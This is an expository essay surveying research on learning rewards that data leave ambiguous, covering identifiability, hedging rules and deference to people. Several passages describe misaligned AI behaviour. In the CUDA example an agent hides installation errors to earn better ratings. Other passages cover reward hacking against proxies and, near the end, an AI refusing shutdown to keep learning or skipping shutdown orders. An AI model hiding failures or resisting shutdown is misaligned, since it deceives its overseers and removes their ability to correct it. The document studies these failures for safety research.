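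An ordering of outcomes is enough to choose between actions whose outcomes are certain, but not between risky ones. Suppose a task has a single step and the judge ranks outcome A above B and B above C. If one action always leads to B and another leads to A or C with equal chance, the ranking doesn't determine which action is better.

| | Value of A, B, C | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
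| Candidate 1 | 10, 4, 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate 2 | 10, 6, 0 | 6 | 5 |

The judge would answer every question the same way under both candidates, but the risky action is best under one and the safe action is best under the other. Longer tasks can reveal more because the judge may be able to compare one A with two Bs in a row.

A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative, just as an imperfect demonstrator can. If the errors follow the Boltzmann pattern with β = 1, the judge will prefer B to A about 0.25% of the time under the first candidate and 1.8% under the second, and a learner can tell these apart with enough comparisons. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and many other kinds of noise don't let the learner do it. A safer remedy is to ask the judge to choose between gambles, for example between getting B for certain and a coin toss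 for A or C. The answers to all such questions reveal the sizes of the gaps as well as their order.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

People who rate AI systems often can't see everything the systems did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an evaluator who sees an incomplete record, forms beliefs about what probably happened, and compares records by their expected value under those beliefs.

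In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can add code to the installation command to hide any error messages. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback treats the evaluator's judgments as if they were about what actually happened, so the agent learns to produce logs that look good. When an installation has a reasonable chance of success, the agent learns to hide errors unless the evaluator is suspicious enough. With the mildest penalty used in the experiments, even an evaluator who thinks a log without CUDA has an 80% chance of concealing a failure isn't suspicious enough, because a visible failure still looks slightly worse. If the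 evaluator is too suspicious, the agent may instead do something people dislike, such as filling the log with needless detail, to prove that it did the work.

Evaluators can't always correct for this by giving different answers. Suppose two outcomes look the same but only one is good, and the action that aims for the good one sometimes fails visibly. The learner has to give both outcomes the same value. If that value is high, the learner will choose the action that reliably leads to the bad outcome, and if the value is low, it will choose neither action.

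These failures come from a false model of the evaluator, so Lang and colleagues ask what remains when the model is right. They assume that the learner knows exactly what the evaluator sees and believes. Let G be the true value of each possible course of events. Theorem 5.2 shows that another candidate G̃ fits all the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a harmless constant. B replaces the value of each course of events with an average over what the evaluator thinks may have happened, and ker B contains the changes whose averages are all zero. Γ adds up rewards over time, and im Γ contains the values that some reward function could produce. So nobody can detect a change in the values if some reward function could produce it and it averages to zero for every record the evaluator might see.

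The CUDA example has such a change. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the feedback determines only the average value of these two kinds of success. Suppose the evaluator thinks they are equally likely and each is actually worth 10. The feedback would fit equally well if a success were worth 0 without error hiding and 20 with it. Suppose also that installation succeeds half the time, and that a failure is worth -5 if the log shows it and -6 if the agent hides it. Here is the value of each action once the drivers are in place.

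| Action | True reward | Alternative that fits the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 2 | 7 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

A learner that picks the alternative will hide errors even on the task it was trained on, despite having a perfect model of the evaluator.

Sometimes the ambiguity disappears. In a second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and then perhaps its library NumPy. If NumPy installs quietly, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. But here the unambiguous logs are enough to determine the value of stopping. Feedback on the shared log gives the average value of stopping and quiet success, so the value of quiet success follows by subtraction.

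Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of these tasks. The standard method never found the best policy, while a learner that modeled the evaluator's limited view found it in three versions. In the fourth, this learner still hid errors because the feedback was ambiguous. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. In both ambiguous cases, the algorithm's inductive bias determined which policy it learned.

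Modeling the evaluator correctly can make things worse. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 1 and 2, and the evaluator can't tell the first two apart and thinks them equally likely. The standard method assigns 1 to both and correctly picks the third. A learner that models the evaluator correctly might instead assign 5 and −3 to the first two, since these also average 1, and pick the first. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that find safe candidate reward functions or act conservatively when several remain. An agent that stayed uncertain about the reward could use that uncertainty here, even on its training tasks.

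In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré use a more realistic model of the evaluator. People think in features, such as whether an answer is correct or well written, rather than assigning probabilities to everything that might have happened on a computer. Their rating depends on how far they believe each feature is present. Suppose an evaluator can't check answers and assumes that only the polished ones are correct. The ratings then show only the combined value of correctness and polish. If the evaluator can also recognize some plain answers as correct, designers can infer the value of each feature from the ratings. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes when the evaluator's beliefs about different records vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Designers don't need the evaluator's exact list of features,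 only a model flexible enough to represent every value function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré propose building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but their paper is theoretical.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

The obvious reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that a learner can start with assumptions about people. People mostly do things for reasons, and a learner that assumes this can rule out both −R and the possibility that a person wants nothing. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann also see promise in a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. But Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn the planner from data in 2019, concluded that the approach has significant practical challenges.

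The cost of a wrong assumption is easiest to see in a case that came up in the comments under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. Someone drinks coffee every day because they can't wake up without it, but would rather drink less. Suppose they have it on nine mornings out of ten. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 concludes that coffee is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more to them than no coffee. If habit adds a pull h that has nothing to do with what they want, the data show only that

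value + h = 2.2

If h = 0, a household robot should make the coffee. If h = 4, the value is −1.8 and the robot should help the person cut down. Observing ten thousand more mornings won't separate the two terms. Observing the person on vacation might, but only if we assume that the habit is weaker there. Allowing for mistakes is also risky. The same commenter pointed out that people who tried heroin would then act as if they wanted it, so an AI might decide that not taking heroin is the mistake.

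An agent that assumes h = 0 has no ambiguity left, and as the mornings go by it becomes almost certain of 2.2. The assumption makes the problem solvable, but it also removes the doubt that might have kept the agent careful, even if the assumption is false. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue for staying close to agnostic, because a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

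The severity of the errors depends on which assumption is wrong. For example, Skalse and Abate point out that most standard models of human behavior ignore people's attitudes to risk and their tendency to discount the future hyperbolically (roughly, to be most impatient about the near term). In earlier work they review, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrink as the models improve. Freedman and colleagues (2020), also reviewed there, found that a mistake about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic.

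Lang and colleagues prove that, for a partly informed evaluator, a small error in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values, provided that a correct model would leave no ambiguity. The multiplier can still be large if different courses of events look almost the same to the evaluator.

Permanent ambiguity doesn't matter in familiar situations if the agent copies what people do, because, as Skalse and Abate note, imitation doesn't require the inferred preferences to be the person's real ones. It also doesn't matter there if designers have a good model of how people act on their preferences and the data contain more than a bare ranking or a partial view. It does matter if the agent is meant to improve on people whose errors are unknown, and doing better than people is one of the main reasons to learn a reward instead of copying a policy.

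## Hedging against rewards that the data leave open

### What the data revise and what they leave alone

An agent that hedges has to weigh reward functions that fit its data equally well. It can compute the weights with Bayes' rule, but if no data could ever distinguish two reward functions, their relative weights stay as its designers set them in the prior.

Suppose the delivery robot starts out with three candidate reward functions. The mild one values ice at 0, the harsh one values ice at −20, and both treat grass as fine to walk on. The third values ice at 0 but makes grass very costly. Their prior probabilities are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. The demonstrators keep walking across the grass, so the third candidate's probability falls to almost nothing. The mild and harsh candidates then share the whole probability in their original proportions, 9 to 1, which gives the 0.9 and 0.1 of the earlier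 example. After that, further demonstrations change nothing. In general, as the data accumulate,

P(R | data) → P(R) / P(F) for R in F, and 0 for every other R

where F is the feasible set and P(F) is the prior probability of all its members together. The posterior converges to the prior restricted to the feasible set.

The harsh candidate's probability doubled from 0.05 to 0.1, although nobody went near any ice. Learning about grass can change this probability because the prior linked grass and ice, but the odds of mild against harsh stay at 9 to 1.

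Statisticians and economists have studied the same situation since at least the 1990s, in what they call set-identified or partially identified models. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split the prior into two parts. Write φ for everything the data can reveal, which for the robot is how people behave on pavement and grass. Then

P(R | data) = Σ P(R | φ) P(φ | data)

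with the sum running over the possible values of φ. The data appear only in the last factor. Giacomini and Kitagawa call the other factor, P(R | φ), unrevisable prior knowledge.

In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) describes this as "no Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian can always analyze a nonidentified model, given a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1), but for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. If the robot's designers had treated ice and grass as unrelated, the value of ice would be one of these quantities, and its probabilities would never change.

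The unrevisable part can also make an agent look better informed than it is. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that in large samples, the smallest sets that hold a chosen share of the posterior probability leave out parts of the estimated feasible set, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its edges. For the robot, the smallest set with 90% of the probability contains only the mild reward function. If the robot planned for the worst case within that set, it would walk straight onto the ice, even though no observation has counted against the harsh reward function.

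### Why averaging ignores the doubt

The robot will therefore always be uncertain about the reward for ice. Whether this makes it careful depends on how it uses that uncertainty to choose actions, and the standard approach is to maximize expected reward.

The value of a policy π under a reward function R is a weighted sum of rewards:

V(π, R) = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a)

where d(s, a) measures how often the policy takes action a in state s, counting later visits for less. These weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. So averaging the values over the candidates gives the same result as averaging the candidates first:

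Σ P(R) V(π, R) = V(π, R̄), where R̄ = Σ P(R) R

A policy that is best on average across the possible reward functions is also best for their mean, R̄, so an agent that can't learn anything more acts as if the mean reward were certain. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) make this point in an appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, the paper behind the lava example. Their robot works out how uncertain it should be about its reward, and if it maximized expected reward, it would ignore that uncertainty.

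In the ice example, the mean value of ice is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−20) = −2. Crossing saves 3 units, for a net gain of 1, so the robot crosses, whether it has seen ten demonstrations or ten million. It behaves exactly like a robot that is certain ice is worth −2.

Increasing the uncertainty doesn't necessarily make the robot more cautious. Suppose it thinks ice is equally likely to be worth 20 or −20. The mean is 0, so the robot crosses. If the values are 1,000 and −1,000, the robot is far more uncertain, but the mean is still 0 and it still crosses.

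An expected-reward maximizer can avoid the ice. If the harsh reward function has probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the mean value of ice is −4, crossing nets −1, and the robot takes the detour. The switch comes at a probability of 0.15. But the robot avoids the ice because its average value is low, and a robot certain that ice was worth −4 would avoid it too. The designers chose the probability, and the demonstrations can't correct it. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022) make the same criticism of Bayesian decisions in economics in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*. With partial identification, the decision depends on the choice of prior even with unlimited data.

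The scale of each candidate reward function also affects the robot's choice, and perfect demonstrators don't reveal it. If the designers double every number in the harsh function, crossing is worth 3 under the mild function and −34 under the harsh one. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is −0.7, so the robot takes the detour. A designer who writes the harsh function with larger numbers gets a more careful robot, probably without noticing.

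### Rules for acting on a feasible set

Other rules use the feasible set differently. It helps to state them in terms of loss, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one under a given reward function:

L(R, π) = max V(π′, R) − V(π, R)

with the maximum taken over all policies π′. The robot loses 3 if it takes the detour and the mild reward function is correct, and 17 if it crosses and the harsh one is correct.

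Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, report that most reward learning methods pick an arbitrary member R̃ of the feasible set and treat it as the truth:

choose π to minimize L(R̃, π)

The result is perfect if R̃ happens to be right, but otherwise the loss may be very large, and the method gives no estimate of how large. An agent built this way has no remaining uncertainty about the reward to make it cautious.

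Bayesian methods minimize the average loss, with a weight w(R) on each member of the feasible set:

choose π to minimize Σ w(R) L(R, π)

This is expected-reward maximization again, since the best achievable value under each R doesn't depend on the policy chosen.

Lazzati and Metelli propose minimizing the worst loss instead:

choose π to minimize max L(R, π), with the maximum over all R in F

A similar rule uses the worst reward rather than the worst loss. It chooses the policy π that maximizes the smallest value of V(π, R) over the rewards R in the feasible set. For the robot, crossing is worth −17 at worst, and the detour is always worth 0.

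| Rule | Harsh reward has probability 0.1 | Harsh reward has probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any member | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Average | Crosses (+1) | Takes the detour (−1) |
| Worst loss | Takes the detour (3 against 17) | Takes the detour (3 against 17) |
| Worst reward | Takes the detour (0 against −17) | Takes the detour (0 against −17) |

Unlike averaging, the two worst-case rules make the robot's caution last. They ignore how probable each reward function is, so the robot takes the detour as long as the harsh reward function remains in the feasible set. Demonstrations on pavement or grass can't remove it from that set.

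The smallest achievable worst loss is also useful as a measurement. Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the data for a task:

I = min over π of max over R in F of L(R, π)

Designers can use the tolerance test of Skalse and colleagues to check whether the ambiguity could matter, and I, the uninformativeness of the demonstrations, to measure how much. The value of I is 0 when one policy is best under every candidate reward function, as in the familiar situations where noisy demonstrations are enough. For the robot's choice between two routes, it is 3. If crossing saved 25 units instead of 3, crossing would be best under both reward functions, and I would be 0 for the same demonstrations. When I is too high, designers can collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

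In a small simulation, Lazzati and Metelli consider a person who values a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A learner that doesn't know these values must estimate how much the person prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible set allows anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't tell which of the two the person prefers. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary member of the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

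The midpoint between candidate rewards may not itself be a candidate. If ice can only be worth 0 or −20 and a learner has to name one value, −10 minimizes the worst error. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the safest reward function to output may lie outside the feasible set. They call this counterintuitive because the field has concentrated on finding members of the set.

Worst-case rules can also require an agent to act at random. If the robot crosses with probability 0.15, its expected loss is 2.55 under either reward function, less than the 3 it could lose by always taking the detour. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to worst-case planning, gives an example with two actions where the agent's worst-case return is proportional to how often it takes the less frequent one, so the best policy takes each action half the time. Randomizing is reasonable for a stream of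 small decisions, but strange for a robot that could break the first time it falls. The same introduction shows that the best worst-case policy can depend on where the agent starts, whereas in ordinary planning one policy is best from every starting point. So a robot that plans again halfway through may abandon its original plan.

Averaging is more practical than minimizing the worst loss, which is computationally hard in general. Once the mean reward is available, averaging takes a single round of ordinary planning.

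### There is no neutral average

Averaging the rewards that fit the demonstrations also looks like a fair compromise. In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend it for transferring behavior learned in one environment to another. They consider picking any one of these rewards too optimistic and worst-case planning possibly too conservative. But the weights are hard to choose when only the demonstrations are known.

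Averaging over the feasible set with equal weight on every reward function doesn't work, because the set is unbounded and the average diverges. Poirier had warned that priors that don't add up to 1 can lead to posteriors that don't either. A common substitute is to give equal weight to all reward functions whose values lie between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that this makes some policies more likely than others even before the agent sees any demonstrations.

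A uniform distribution over rewards can favor some choices over others, as an example with three doors shows. Two of the doors give a single reward each, and the third leads to a short corridor where the visitor collects two rewards in a row. All four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, with no discounting. The sum of two rewards varies more than a single reward, so it is more often the largest of the three totals (and more often the smallest). The third door is best in about 36% of draws, and each of the others in about 32%. Using this distribution therefore means assuming that people are more likely to prefer the corridor than either of the other doors, even if the aim was to assume nothing.

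Lazzati and Metelli correct this by bounding other quantities. They limit how much the person can expect to collect in total and how much better one action can be than another, rather than the rewards themselves. With suitable limits, all policies that the person might demonstrate become equally likely. They then work out the centroid, meaning the average of all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations and respect the limits. It has a simple form. For a perfect demonstrator, up to rescaling, it is 1 for the demonstrated action in each state the demonstrator visited and 0 for every other action there. For a noisy demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model and visits every state, it is

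R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

so common actions score higher than rare ones.

For states that a perfect demonstrator never visited, their algorithm gives every action a reward of 1/k, where k is the number of actions. The step from pavement onto ice scores 0, because the demonstrator visited the pavement but never made that move. With four actions, each further step across the ice scores 0.25, and repeating a demonstrated move on pavement scores 1. The robot therefore prefers to repeat demonstrated moves, though nobody considered ice when choosing the strength of that preference.

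Lazzati and Metelli found a related tendency in simulations where they reversed the controls on a 10-by-10 grid, so that the action for moving right moved the agent left. When the agent planned with the centroid, it tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the squares where the demonstrator had taken them. This is sensible if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves, but less so if the demonstrator pressed "right" to reach something on the right. They also note that a prior that treats all policies evenly in the old environment may not do so in the new one. Averaging over rewards can therefore favor some policies, without this being obvious, in new environments, where hedging is mostly needed.

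### Where the worst case ends and what to measure it from

A worst-case rule doesn't require weighting the reward functions, but it does require deciding which ones to consider. The feasible set is unbounded, so for any policy it contains reward functions that make the loss arbitrarily large. Every policy therefore has an infinite worst-case loss, and the rule can't be used to choose between them. The usual solution is to consider only rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli object that it isn't clear what bias this introduces.

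In the ice example, the robot's choice can depend on the bound. Suppose the designers allow ice to be worth anything from −b to b. If the robot plans for the worst reward, it values crossing at 3 − b. It crosses if b is 2 and takes the detour if b is 4 or 4,000.

A robot that minimizes the worst loss instead crosses, however large b is. It can lose at most b − 3 by crossing, but it can lose b + 3 by taking the detour, because the ice it avoided might have been worth b. The robot took the detour under the same rule earlier, but only because ice could then be bad and not good. Its caution about bad ice therefore depends on how good the designers think ice might be. If ice can be worth anything from −20 to some positive number, the robot starts crossing when that number passes 14.

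Data can show that an assumed bound is too tight, but not that it is too loose. Christensen and colleagues consider whether to offer job training to young people in Germany, using 14 randomized trials from other places and groups. They assume that the effect in Germany differs from the effect in each trial by at most C times the difference between the two populations. An earlier analysis had set C to 0.025, but no single effect for Germany was consistent with all the trials at that value, so they raised it to 0.25. The trials were also consistent with a C of 2.5, which would have given much wider bounds on the effect in Germany.

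Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, run into the missing bound from another direction. Their designer has a proxy, a reward function that only approximates what people want, and a reference policy that shows which situations are familiar. The true reward can be any function whose correlation with the proxy is r in the situations that the reference policy visits. Outside those situations the correlation restricts nothing, so the worst reward there is arbitrarily bad. Their guarantee covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy wouldn't do. For these, the improvement over the reference policy is at least

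r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E²)

where E is the policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The true reward has a standard deviation of 1 as well. χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Take a policy with E = 1 and χ² = 2. If r is 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46 and the agent should adopt the policy. If r is 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the agent is better off with the reference policy. Designers set r, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to trade robustness against fidelity to the proxy.

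Planning for the worst reward also needs a reference point. Under the mild reward function, crossing is worth 3 and the detour 0. Under the harsh one, crossing is worth −17 and the detour 0. Adding 20 to both routes under the harsh function doesn't change the preferences or behavior of the person it describes, so no data could count against the change. But crossing is then worth 3 under that function and the detour 20. The worst case across the two functions is now 3 for crossing and 0 for the detour, so the robot crosses.

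Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that rewards are relative, so a worst-case planner has to compare them with something. If every candidate reward function gives some option a value of 0, the planner will choose that option unless another one beats it under every candidate. The reference point therefore determines the agent's default. They compare three reference points and expect the right choice to depend on the situation. A robot that measures rewards from its starting position tends to stay put when it is very unsure. A robot that measures them from what it would have experienced in training tries to reproduce that experience. A robot using the third compares each route with the other available routes under the same reward function.

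Measuring losses instead of rewards removes the need for a reference point, because a constant added to both routes cancels. The robot loses 17 by crossing and 3 by taking the detour, whether or not the extra 20 is added. But under the worst-loss rule, the robot crossed the ice for every value of b, and the rule's choice still depends on the units used for each candidate reward.

### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

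Critics of worst-case planning usually complain that it makes agents too conservative to be useful. The delivery robot takes the detour when the harsh reward function has probability 0.1, and it would still take it if the probability were one in a billion. This is a serious problem in unfamiliar places, because the data leave the reward of anything new completely open, so the robot will avoid a new kind of paving as firmly as it avoids ice.

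It also requires a familiar option. Suppose fresh snow covers the detour, and snow could also be worth −20. At worst, crossing the ice brings −17 and the detour −20, so the robot crosses. When every option is unfamiliar, the worst cases are all about equally bad, and the choice depends on small differences like the 3 units here.

Economists have made a similar complaint about their own methods. Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest dropping the part of the prior that data cannot revise and reporting the range of conclusions that every possible version of it would support. For the robot, the probability of the harsh reward function could then be anything from 0 to 1. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) think that a single prior and complete ambiguity can both represent a researcher's knowledge poorly. In slides for the same paper, Giacomini and colleagues point out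 that the full set of priors is huge and can include one that gives an extreme scenario a probability of 1, which is the prior a planner acts on when it plans for the worst reward.

An alternative is to use a smaller set of priors that still reflects some probabilistic belief. Suppose the designers are confident that the probability of the harsh reward function is between 0.05 and 0.2. The worst average for crossing is 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1, so a robot that plans for the worst of these priors takes the detour. If they narrow the range to between 0.05 and 0.12, the worst average is 0.6 and the robot crosses. A one-in-a-billion chance of disaster on an unfamiliar surface no longer stops it. This seems the most reasonable of the compromises, because the robot's caution depends on how unsure its designers are about the prior as well as on the stakes. But the designers have to choose the range themselves,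 and they can't use the demonstrations to check whether it is right.

Another reply is to be pessimistic only about what the data can't settle. Christensen and colleagues' rule considers the worst case over the feasible set but averages over ordinary statistical uncertainty about where that set lies. Under this rule, the robot would average over its doubts about grass, which would shrink as demonstrations accumulate. It would stay just as cautious about ice, because that ambiguity is permanent.

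Designers can also restrict the form of the candidate reward functions. In one version of their method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out many extreme candidates, and people can read the worst-case reward to see which features the agent is guarding against. In several simulated environments, both versions did better in the worst case than an earlier method that only penalizes the agent for departing from the reference policy. The restriction is safe only if the list of features includes everything that matters, such as ice.

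*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that worst-case sets contain many reward functions that differ only by potential shaping and so lead to the same behavior. An algorithm searching for the worst reward can waste steps moving between these equivalent functions and stop too early. Removing the redundant ones leaves a smaller set with the same best worst-case value, so the agent plans more efficiently and is just as cautious.

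A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the average. With the original probabilities, crossing has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 20 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 6. A robot that subtracts k standard deviations from the mean takes the detour when k is more than 1/6. However, this penalty also lowers the score of an option that might turn out better than expected. If the uncertain value of ice were +20 instead of −20, crossing would have a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation of 6. With k = 1, the robot would score crossing at −1 and take the detour, although crossing is better under both candidate rewards.

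Planning for the worst reward avoids that mistake, but it also makes the robot pass up good things it can't tell from bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their risk-averse robot, which avoids lava, would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. They expect that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking its designer follow-up questions.

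## Deferring to people when the uncertainty never ends

None of the rules for hedging lets the delivery robot message its owner when it reaches the edge of the ice, though that is the obvious thing to do. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer might change what the robot does, so the value of asking depends on what the owner knows and what the robot has already learned.

### What a person's decision is worth

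*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) describes a robot considering an action worth U to a person. The robot wants U to be high, but only the person knows its value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Acting at once is worth the average of U. Waiting is worth at least as much if the person is rational, because the person allows the action only when U is positive. The robot's incentive to wait is the gap between waiting and the better of its other two choices:

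Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero, because the person's decision removes the cases where U is below zero and keeps those where it is above.

In the ice example, suppose the detour is worth 0. Crossing is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and −17 with probability 0.1, which averages 1. If the owner knows how bad the ice is and can stop the robot, the robot crosses only in the good case, so the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Suppose the time and attention a message takes reduce the value by 0.5. Asking is then worth 2.2, compared with 1 for crossing without asking, so the robot asks. Once it has the answer, asking again would lose another 0.5 and gain nothing.

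All of this depends on the person's decision being linked to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person's use of the switch with a lightning strike. If the robot expects to be stopped at random, whatever U is, waiting is never better than both acting and switching itself off. A person who is sometimes wrong falls between this case and that of a person who always decides correctly.

| How often the owner's answer is right | Asking | Crossing unasked | What the robot does |
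|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2.2 | 1 | Asks |
| 80% | 1.32 | 1 | Asks |
| 70% | 0.88 | 1 | Crosses |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.5 | 1 | Crosses |

In the last row the robot would ignore the answer and cross anyway, so it would get 1 minus the penalty for sending the message. The break-even point is about 73%. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

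Designers might try to strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. The robot would then wait more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also becomes less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The worst-case rules differ on whether the robot should ask the owner. If it asks, it ends up with 2.5 under the mild reward function and −0.5 under the harsh one, where it loses 0.5 by sending the message and then takes the detour. A robot that plans for the worst reward takes the detour without asking, because the detour gives it 0 and asking could leave it with −0.5. A robot that minimizes its worst loss asks, because it can then lose at most 0.5, compared with 3 if it takes the detour. If the owner's answer is worthless, this second robot takes the detour instead. That pattern seems right, although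 the rule still has the problems with units and bounds described earlier.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the off-switch result isn't a general recipe for AI systems that accept correction, because an AI can have a better option than deferring. Astral Codex Ten explains the argument with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

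The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. This is strong evidence against blue paperclips, so two theories remain, that people want red paperclips and that they want yellow staples. If the best possible outcome under the true theory scores 1, switching to red paperclips scores 0.5 on average, and so does making half red paperclips and half yellow staples. If the AI lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they want by themselves, and if they would achieve 0.7, being switched off is the best of these options.

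But the AI can also refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is true, and then act on it. If finding out lowers the payoff by 0.1, this option is worth 0.9. The AI still has reason to learn what people want and may question them, but it won't let them stop it. In the off-switch game, asking people and accepting their veto were the same act because the switch was the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

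The AI can resist before it finishes learning. Yudkowsky points out that it can foresee the day when it has gathered all the evidence it can, and will protect itself now so that it can act then.

Stuart Russell, whose group at Berkeley developed assistance games, replied that even "do nothing, keep observing" is an action the AI should first propose to people. People might have good reason to object if the AI was using scarce resources or standing on a railway track. The AI would have no reason to check only if observing were guaranteed to be harmless, and Russell saw no problem with that case. His reply is fair for the off-switch game, but it assumes that the AI treats people's objections as evidence about its true goal. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI already knows that people would rather switch it off, and its theories imply that they'd be worse off if they did.

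### Does permanent ambiguity answer the argument?

Suppose the AI can never find out which of the two remaining theories is true. Staying on is now worth only 0.5, because the AI will have to guess, while being switched off is still worth 0.7. It seems an ambiguity the AI can't resolve would make it defer for good.

Yudkowsky considered this way out and rejected it. People can achieve 0.7 in one of two ways. They might make whichever they want, red paperclips or yellow staples, in which case an AI that stays on can watch them and learn which theory is true. Or they might do something worth 0.7 under either theory. Watching them then teaches the AI nothing, but it can do the same thing itself, probably better. So the AI can't believe both that people's choices will reflect their true wants and that it has nothing to learn from those choices.

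The argument assumes that the AI can observe whatever makes people's decisions good and then make equally good decisions itself. This may be false of a weak system, but it is a reasonable assumption about the very capable systems that worried Yudkowsky.

The ice is a smaller example of the same problem. The robot has a good reason to ask the owner about it, but no longer has that reason once the owner answers.

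Other ambiguities would remain whatever the owner replied. The owner may have no view about ice and answer at random. Or the robot may not know how the owner's words relate to what the owner wants, as with the reversed rewards of Armstrong and Mindermann, where someone who wants R and an anti-rational person who wants −R would give the same "no". In such cases asking is worth 0.5 and crossing is worth 1, so the robot plans with the mean reward and crosses. It never sends a message about ice, even though it stays unsure about it for as long as it runs.

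Doubt makes the robot defer to people only if they can resolve it, and only until they do. Permanent ambiguity therefore can't by itself make the robot defer forever, though it can make the robot hedge forever under a suitable rule.

### Where deference is renewed

A robot could still go on deferring if new questions kept replacing the ones its owner had answered. After the ice it may meet wet leaves, then a cattle grid, then a freshly painted floor. If each has its own 0.1 chance of being as bad as the harsh reward function makes ice, the robot gains 1.2 on average each time it messages its owner instead of crossing.

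How often this happens depends on how the robot's prior links different surfaces. If the designers treated all slippery surfaces as equally good or bad, one answer about ice also settles the question for leaves and paint. If they treated the surfaces as unrelated, the robot has to ask about each one. With a prior that generalizes well, the robot asks fewer questions but sooner runs out of reasons to defer to people.

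michaelcohen believes that an agent's expected information gains, added up over its whole life, come to a finite total. If so, deference has to fade. Results of this kind usually assume that the agent's prior gives the truth some positive probability. The assumption fails if unrelated surfaces keep arriving forever, because the probability of any complete list of answers shrinks to 0 as the list grows. A robot in such a world could go on asking indefinitely, but most robots will probably meet fewer new surfaces each year.

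New situations also give the robot a reason to stay switched on. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds. The robot proposes an action in the first round, and the person tells it to shut down. If there were only one round, the robot would obey, because it has just learned that the action is worse than nothing. With 99 rounds left, it does better to skip a turn and propose something else than to shut down. The robot would also obey in the longer game if the person could say "wait". The person would then say "wait" when a better action is available and "shut down" only when none is, so the robot could infer from a shutdown order that it has nothing useful left to do.

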